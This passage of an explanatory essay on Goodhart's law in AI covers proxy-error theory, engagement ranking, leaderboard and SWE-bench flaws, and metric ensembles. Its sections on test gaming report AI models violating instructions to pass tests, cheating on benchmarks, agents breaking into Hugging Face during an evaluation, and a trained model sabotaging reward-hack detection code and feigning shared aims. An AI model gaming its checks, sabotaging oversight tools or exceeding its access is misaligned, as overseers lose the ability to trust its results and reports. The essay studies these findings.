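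El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the metric as the goal plus an independent error. They keep only the top share α of scores and study how the correlation between metric and goal changes as α shrinks. If the correlation approaches zero, they call the Goodhart effect weak, and further optimisation is useless. If it turns negative, they call the effect strong, and further optimisation does harm. Researchers have since added the term benign for cases where optimisation keeps helping.

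The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Normally distributed errors have a light tail, so very large ones practically never happen. Errors that follow a power law have a heavy tail, where each doubling in size makes them rarer only by a fixed factor, such as 8.

| Goal | Error | Result of ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
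| Normal | Normal | Correlation falls towards zero very slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Expected goal rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Expected goal rises, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal's | Correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail than the goal's | Correlation becomes negative |

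In the first row, El-Mhamdi and Hoang label the normal case a very weak Goodhart effect because the correlation falls, but the regression formula shows that a higher score still predicts a better outcome. In the third row, "harm" means a worse result than milder selection would have given, but not worse than no selection at all.

The correlation can turn negative even when the error has nothing to do with the goal, because a worse answer needs a larger error to reach the threshold and, with a power law, larger errors also tend to overshoot by more. Suppose the threshold is 10 and errors above any given size exceed that size by half on average. An answer worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, so those that pass have an average score of 14.5. An answer worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those that pass average 15, so among the answers that pass, the worse ones score higher on average.

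El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be when errors have heavy tails. If the overall correlation between metric and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit would be about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures don't apply generally. For normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, the paper's approximate condition allows selection down to about one in 50 billion. Even with heavy tails, the limit can be far stricter than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, the formula gives a limit of about one in 256, but the harm began only at around one in four million. A designer who knows only the correlation therefore can't work out when to stop.

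Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, obtain similar results for the training of language models. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the minimum score for accepting an output eventually returns the expected goal value to its average over all outputs. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value rises without limit.

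Kwa and colleagues then tested two open-source reward models, using 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two fairly small models, and nobody can sample more than a tiny part of the possible text. To explain why other experiments had nevertheless found that quality eventually falls when developers optimise against reward models, they suggested that the errors are not independent of the goal.

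### When the error depends on the goal

Independence means that a grader is as likely to overrate a terrible answer by 50 points as it is to overrate a good one by the same amount. This is often unrealistic. For example, a model that invents facts can write exactly what a grader wants to read, while an honest model may have to admit that it doesn't know.

In 2025, researchers examined what happens when the goal and the error are not assumed to be independent. They found that dependence does not change the type of Goodhart effect when both have light tails. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, they gave an example in which over-optimisation occurs at a rate inversely proportional to the heaviness of the error's tail. Tails therefore still matter without independence, but a designer also has to consider which outputs receive the large errors.

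Even when errors have light tails, optimisation can achieve less if they depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a normal distribution and the grader makes errors only on answers of middling quality. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. As the threshold rises, the selected answers are increasingly likely to be middling ones with large errors, so their expected quality stays bounded, whereas with independent normal errors it would rise without limit. Both outcomes are consistent with the 2025 result if they count as weak, a category that in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work includes both a plateau and a slow rise.

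In the worst case, selecting more strongly on the metric makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the metric's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. A designer who checked only the error's average and variance would miss the problem.

Feedback between a system and its users may create such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to want whatever they have already seen. They sampled 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a metric that underestimated how easily the user became addicted. The metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version with the highest metric score achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

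The simulation shows how little a correlation of 0.8 guarantees. It also illustrates a weakness of testing on fixed historical data, which cannot show how users will change after release. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the size of the metric's error, and they don't present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

### Is the slogan true?

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, has two possible meanings. If a good measure is one that people can take at face value, the slogan is nearly always right, because selection makes almost any inexact score overstate the goal. If a good measure is one that still leads to better choices, the slogan needs three premises:

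1. The metric differs from the goal.
2. Someone optimises it hard enough to reach cases where the difference matters.
3. In those cases, a higher score no longer goes with a better outcome, whether because of heavy-tailed errors, a changed relationship, a missing causal link or gaming.

The first premise fails for a chess program whose designer wants it to win games and trains it on wins. The third fails when errors are normally distributed and independent, as in the regression example. It also fails when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. The metric then tracks the goal more closely at very high scores, because such scores usually come from exceptionally good outcomes.

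The second premise depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But it also proves that, however little information a designer can supply, some proxy will improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". A metric that is useful for training a weak system could therefore be dangerous for training a strong one.

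Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that heavy optimisation plausibly produces a strong Goodhart effect by default, because a better outcome requires narrow conditions and developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

A developer who doesn't know the shape of the error cannot rule out a strong effect, which is a good reason for caution when a failure would be irreversible. But this uncertainty doesn't establish that strong effects are the usual result, because the error may not have a heavy tail. The slogan is best treated as a warning to check the third premise, and the warning becomes more serious as optimisation gets stronger.

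A developer may be able to notice during training when optimising the metric stops helping, even if nobody can predict that point in advance. *Better Call Reward* proposes tracking the correlation between the metric and the true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards zero or below signals trouble. But the correlation also falls among top scores when errors are normally distributed and optimisation is still helping, so a drop could be a false alarm.

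The paper's second indicator largely avoids this problem by comparing gains since the start of training:

gap = rise in metric − a × rise in goal

The number a comes from the first tenth of the training run, where the paper assumes that the metric and the goal rise in proportion. Suppose the metric rises by 2 points for each point of the goal, as in the regression example with equal variances, so a is 2. If the metric has risen by 4 and the goal by 2, the gap is zero. If the metric's rise then reaches 6 while the goal's stays at 2, the gap is 2, and the developer has a reason to stop training. Both indicators require measurements of the goal itself, which a developer may be able to make for only a small sample of outputs.

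## Perverse effects documented in AI

Showing that a metric has harmed its goal requires measuring the goal itself, and people usually adopt a metric because the goal is hard to measure. Many reported cases in AI are therefore anecdotes. The better evidence concerns platforms that rank content, developers who compete for benchmark scores, and AI models that game their own tests.

### Platforms and engagement

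A social media platform can't ask its users how they feel about every post, so it records engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicking, replying, sharing and watching. Its ranking algorithm predicts which posts a user will engage with and shows those first. Engagement is a natural proxy for satisfaction because people spend time on things they like, but they also stop to read things that annoy them.

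YouTube used watch time in this way. In 2012 Google wrote on its blog that more viewing signalled that viewers were happier with what they had found. Thomas and Uminsky contrast this with the account of Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who says the metric favoured conspiracy theories because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying watch more YouTube. His explanation is plausible, but it does not separate what the algorithm promoted from what viewers were looking for. Later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites.

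In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's engagement-based algorithm. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets from both sets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

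The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations (0.2 is usually considered a small effect).

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
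| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The metric rose, but users valued the tweets only slightly more overall and valued the political ones less. Anger seems to be a cause, since it can make someone reply to a tweet whether or not they are glad to have seen it.

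The Twitter study is good evidence about what the algorithm selected in early 2023, but weaker evidence about lasting harm. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and it covered only one moment. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which ran for up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on political polarisation.

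Milli and colleagues also tried ranking each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. Users' stated preferences are also a proxy, and optimising them could leave people hearing mainly from their own side. Chatbot developers run a similar risk when they train on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

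### Developers and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

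In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 2 million of these contests and found that several large companies had privately tested many unreleased variants of their models on the site. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. A company could then release the best-scoring variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests n variants with the same true level β, and each receives a score of β plus a random error that averages zero:

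score of variant k = β + e_k

best score = β + max(e_1, …, e_n)

The largest error is never smaller than e_1, and it is larger whenever another variant's error exceeds e_1. Its average is therefore greater than the average of e_1, which is zero. If the errors are independent and normal, the amount by which it is greater depends only on n and the standard error σ, the typical size of an error.

| Variants tested | Expected excess | If σ is 5 points | If σ is 11 points |
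|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 11 | 25 |

This is a regressional effect, and it can occur even when every test is run honestly. Singh and colleagues looked for it in practice by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, or a σ of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins.

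LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

The more important disagreement is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in their simulation, but in another they give about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table's result for a σ of 5. An 11-point lead means winning only about 51.6% of votes, but it can change the ranking of closely matched models.

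LMArena adds that the excess disappears as new people vote. If the first 3,000 votes overstate a model's score by 11 points, another 3,000 unbiased votes would cut the excess in the combined score to about 5.5 points. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena plans to label the model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. The label would help readers, but a new model gets most of its publicity at launch, before those votes come in.

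Actual variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best one reflects a better model. LMArena considers this a benefit, and says that any developer may test several variants if there is capacity. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replies that letting companies hide their other results encourages them to game the system and conceals how consistently they build good models.

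In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment does show that a developer with more Arena data could improve on that kind of test without improving much in general.

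Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The paper has many authors from Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs the leaderboard. The case is strong evidence that developers selected among private scores and that such selection inflates scores, but weak evidence that the inflation is large.

A gap between scores and usefulness can also grow without selective reporting. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which benchmarks gave more weight to coding and reasoning than customers did. Simulated developers who followed the scores invested in the wrong mix of skills, although nobody had programmed them to cheat. Because the researchers built the mismatch into the simulation, the result suggests how real developers might behave but isn't evidence that they behave this way.

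### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can solve real programming problems. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and describes a bug or a missing feature. The model changes the code, and an automated grader then runs tests hidden from the model. Some tests check the requested change, and the rest check that existing features still work.

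The tests in SWE-bench came from the programmers who originally solved each problem, and they often suited only that solution. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people judging each. OpenAI removed the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, and built a new benchmark of 500 tasks from the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original. The new benchmark had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose within each difficulty level, so the old tests had probably been rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably already seen some of the tasks.

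By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a new audit. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that reject correct answers. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention.

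The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3 and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a programmer who had never seen the answers could score at most 84%, barely above the best model's score.

Some models had prior knowledge of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about them, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce specific wording from a task or the original programmer's solution in at least some cases. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

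Unfair tests lower scores, while memorised solutions raise them, especially where a test demands a detail that a model could know only from the original solution. As the best models approached the highest score possible without memorised solutions, memorisation could therefore account for more of any further gain. OpenAI drew this conclusion, stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The mechanism is causal, because seeing the answers raises the score without improving the skill, and it can happen without any developer intending it. The audit is good evidence that contamination occurred, but it did not estimate how many points contamination added.

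Passing the tests also overstates how useful the code is. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by humans. The maintainers did not know who had written each change. The projects had accepted all 47 human-written changes years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would count as 50%.

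Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated grader's scores. Maintainers rejected some changes for their style, but others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of producing acceptable work.

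A gap of this kind shows that the grader is an imperfect proxy, but not that optimisation made it a worse one. A Goodhart effect should make the gap widen as scores rise. METR estimated that acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the estimate was not significant at the 5% level. The estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that had been the best at their release.

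Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to avoid the earlier faults. According to the company's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, experts clarified vague task descriptions, and the public tasks came from projects whose licences should discourage developers from training on the code. In eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation OpenAI had made earlier in 2026. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Many had tests that were too strict or descriptions that were vague or misleading. Others had tests so incomplete that a partial solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

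These figures imply that the top score of 80.3%, or about 587 passes, included many passes on broken tasks. Even if the model solved every sound task, at least 56 of its passes were on tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Incomplete tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers', so they probably don't explain all of these passes. The others could come from good guesses, memorised solutions, or faults that made a task unfair but not impossible.

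Independent evidence also suggests that the benchmark is flawed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an earlier audit that classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied existing solutions instead of writing their own.

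### Models that game their tests

Copying a solution is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI system games a metric by getting a high score without doing the intended task. Cases of reward hacking are hard to count in ordinary benchmark results because a pass obtained by cheating looks like any other pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a list in ascending order while the test accepts only descending order. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so the pass rate measures how often models violate the instructions to pass the tests. On one set of altered SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

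The design gives unusually clear evidence that models will violate instructions in order to pass a test. It does not show how often they do so when an honest solution exists, and some models may have treated the tests as a better guide than the instructions to what the user wanted. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, which suggests that developers can reduce some of this behaviour with little effort.

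Reward hacking can make a score almost meaningless. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

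The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model tries 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in this rate changes the horizon a lot. The correct rule depends on the claim being made. An employer who wants finished work should count cheating as failure, but that would understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly.

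Many agent benchmarks leave room for this behaviour. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. The consequences can also reach beyond the test. OpenAI agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR reported in August 2026 that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the scoring worked.

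### Whether reward hacking spreads

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests also becomes less trustworthy in general. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, they tested it in situations unrelated to passing the coding tests.

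The model's behaviour got worse in several ways. It cooperated with malicious users and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about other goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

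In one variation, the training instructions described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of its other bad behaviour disappeared, so cheating alone doesn't seem to cause that behaviour. Probably, a model trained to do something it has learned to classify as wrong also picks up other behaviour that goes with wrongdoing.

This is a controlled experiment, so it is much better evidence of cause and effect than a collection of incidents. However, the researchers supplied information on how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. The experiment shows that reward hacking can spread to other behaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training.

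### Benchmarks that held up

Heavy use does not always ruin a benchmark. The best evidence predates the era of large language models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years. They followed the original collection procedures and ran existing models on the new images.

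"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) tested existing image classifiers on new images collected in much the same way as the original test sets. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models ranked in much the same order, and gains on the old images corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. If years of competition had merely fitted models to the old tests, these gains should have shrunk or disappeared. The paper concludes that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

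In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on one set of data. The organisers decide the final ranking on another set that participants never see. The two scores usually agreed closely despite the repeated attempts, and there was little evidence of substantial overfitting.

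Both results involve weaker optimisation pressure than language models are now under. The image models' developers learned about the test mainly through their scores, and each score reveals little about any single answer. A language model may be trained on the questions and answers themselves, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

Contamination inflates scores more for some models than for others. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models on new questions written to match GSM8K's. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower, and the models more likely to reproduce the old questions tended to show larger drops. But many of the strongest models showed little or no drop, and every model could solve new problems to some extent. Contamination was therefore not the main reason for high scores.

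## Using several metrics, separately or combined

Most of the harm described so far came from relying on a single metric, such as engagement or a leaderboard score. A designer can add other metrics and either keep them separate (diversification) or combine them into one score (aggregation). For example, a company with a customer-support assistant might look at solved problems, waiting times and privacy breaches side by side, or combine them into a score to rank two assistants. Training usually requires some aggregation, because it works by increasing a single number.

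Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a slate of metrics and advise against combining them into a single score. They argue that it is harder to game several metrics at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which used to base bonuses on billable hours alone and switched to seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. The example illustrates a slate well, but they give no evidence that the lawyers behaved differently afterwards.

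### Why people neglect what nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who pays a worker to do several tasks. One of their examples is a teacher who can work on basic skills, which tests measure, or on higher-order thinking, which tests don't. Call the teacher's effort on these t₁ and t₂. The employer sees only a noisy test score and pays according to it:

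pay = α(t₁ + error) + β

Here β is a fixed wage and α is the reward per point. The teacher keeps adding effort to a task until a little more would cost them as much as it earns. If both tasks draw on the same time and energy, a higher α raises t₁ and lowers t₂. The best α for the employer and teacher together is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort rises, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the teacher takes away from thinking skills for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The denominator reduces the reward when the score is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r).

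Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10, an extra hour on thinking skills is worth 15, and the teacher spends 0.8 fewer hours on thinking skills for each extra hour on basic skills. The numerator is then 10 − 15 × 0.8 = −2, so paying for test scores would do more harm than good, even if the test measured basic skills perfectly. If the two kinds of teaching made each other easier, C₁₂ would be negative and the reward should be larger.

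Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without some attention to detail, that the builder finds an hour on either task equally tiring, and that the builder will willingly do some work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to put all their effort into punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus.

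The assumption about willing work matters most for AI. A model may be courteous before anyone rewards it for closing tickets, but that reward does nothing to keep it courteous. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, which is easier to apply to AI, is to group the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. For example, a company could train one model heavily on calculating refunds, where a program can check the answer, and use a separate, lightly trained model to talk to upset customers.

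### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the worker with a machine that never stops optimising. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. Because resources are limited, the machine can eventually increase the attributes in its objective only by reducing the others.

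Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The table follows one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

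| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout the run, while true utility peaks and then falls below its starting value. A designer who checked only the first half would conclude that the objective worked.

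Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that much worse outcomes are possible. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimisation will eventually bring utility down to that level or below if these conditions hold:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one common reason.
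- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The machine pushes its objective as high as it can go, and nobody changes the objective.

The theorem covers every way of combining the listed attributes, so better weights can't prevent the loss. But its conditions are strong. In the table, the floor of zero limits the damage to a drop from 16 to 14.1. Many omitted attributes have a floor in practice, and the theorem does not establish how bad the outcome is when they reach it.

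If the machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, gains in the right objective would be real gains. But designers would have to protect attributes they failed to list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who regularly changes the objective to cover whichever attributes currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement for a while, as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the objective. The result is a good argument for revising a set of metrics regularly instead of trying to get it right once.

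### When a rough measure helps

If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, the school gets no credit for teaching science, art or physical education. Manheim argues that even a rudimentary or biased measure of the neglected subjects can help. Hours of art lessons are a poor measure of what pupils learn, but if the score includes them, a school can't abolish the lessons without lowering its score.

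The recommendation example gives the same result. If the designers add a measure of diversity that captures only half its value, the machine ends at 6.7 for revenue, 6.7 for engagement quality and 3.3 for diversity. Well-being still falls to zero, but true utility ends at 16.7 instead of 14.1, slightly above where it started.

An extra metric adds little if people can exploit it in the same way as the old one. Manheim gives the example of a school that responds to cheating on tests by testing more subjects. The cheating continues, and the extra tests take up more lesson time. The designer also has to look for loopholes in each new metric.

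A rough measure can even make things worse if it rewards a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple example in which an agent can collect a small reward for staying at an intermediate step. Suppose a support assistant earns 100 points for solving a problem and then waits 50 turns for the next customer, which averages about 2 points a turn. Its developer notices that good answers often follow a clarifying question, and adds 5 points per question. The assistant now scores highest by asking questions forever, because that earns 5 points every turn. Rewarding only one question per customer would remove this incentive.

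### Measures that share their errors

Designers also combine several measures of the same thing, hoping that their mistakes will cancel. Suppose k graders score an answer, and each score equals the true quality plus an error with variance v. If r is the correlation between any two graders' errors, the error in their average has this variance:

(1/k²)(kv + k(k − 1)rv) = v(1/k + r(k − 1)/k)

The sum kv + k(k − 1)rv contains k variances, each equal to v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Dividing it by k² gives the variance of the average, rv + (1 − r)v/k. Adding graders shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change rv.

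| Number of graders | Error variance left, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 90% |

When graders' errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, the average of ten graders still has 55% of the error variance of a single grader, so its typical error is about 74% as large. Ten such graders reduce error only as much as about 1.8 independent graders would. Going from five graders to ten doubles the cost and removes another 5% of the single-grader variance.

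Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four AI judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between their errors. They also cite a paper by Kohli in which, according to its title, nine judges amount to two effective votes. Their own estimate may be too low, because they measured the judges' errors against another AI judge. They prove that independent mistakes by this reference judge look exactly like mistakes shared by all the other judges.

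Comparing the judges with one another can't reveal an error they all share, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If four judges all overrate long answers by 2 points, their scores are the same as if those answers really were 2 points better. A developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as the result of a program that checks the answer or a customer's report of whether the problem went away.

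### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models that do the same job. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, each with a different random seed. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, so the researchers could see when true quality fell. They compared three ways of combining the five models' scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

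The ways of combining scores give different results when one grader makes a large mistake. If four graders give a poor answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 12, the average is 4 and the lowest score is 2. The variance is 16, so subtracting half of it from the average gives −4. Averaging lets a language model exploit one faulty grader, whereas using the lowest score protects against this as long as at least one grader still gives the poor answer a low score.

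Coste and colleagues found that this protection worked when they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. When they made a quarter of the training labels wrong, true quality eventually fell if they used the average, but not if they used either of the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original model stopped it.

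*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was less optimistic. The study used human preference data to compare two kinds of ensemble, each made up of five reward models. In one, the models shared their pretraining, the long initial training on general text, and differed only in the later training on ratings. In the other, each model had its own pretraining run. On a summarisation task, a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best of several outputs, and a larger reward model compared the picks with the original model's output. Picks by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons, against 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the one with separate pretraining.

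Even in the more diverse ensemble, the reward models shared serious errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter and less numerically detailed. In each case all five reward models favoured the change, so no way of combining them could have prevented it. Coste and colleagues may have missed such problems because their preference labels came from a model rather than people.

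Later researchers looked for ensembles that need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three scoring heads to one shared network and found that they performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other designs, including models with several specialised sub-networks, which generally increase the computation needed for scoring. Sharing a network reduces computation, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes shared errors more likely.

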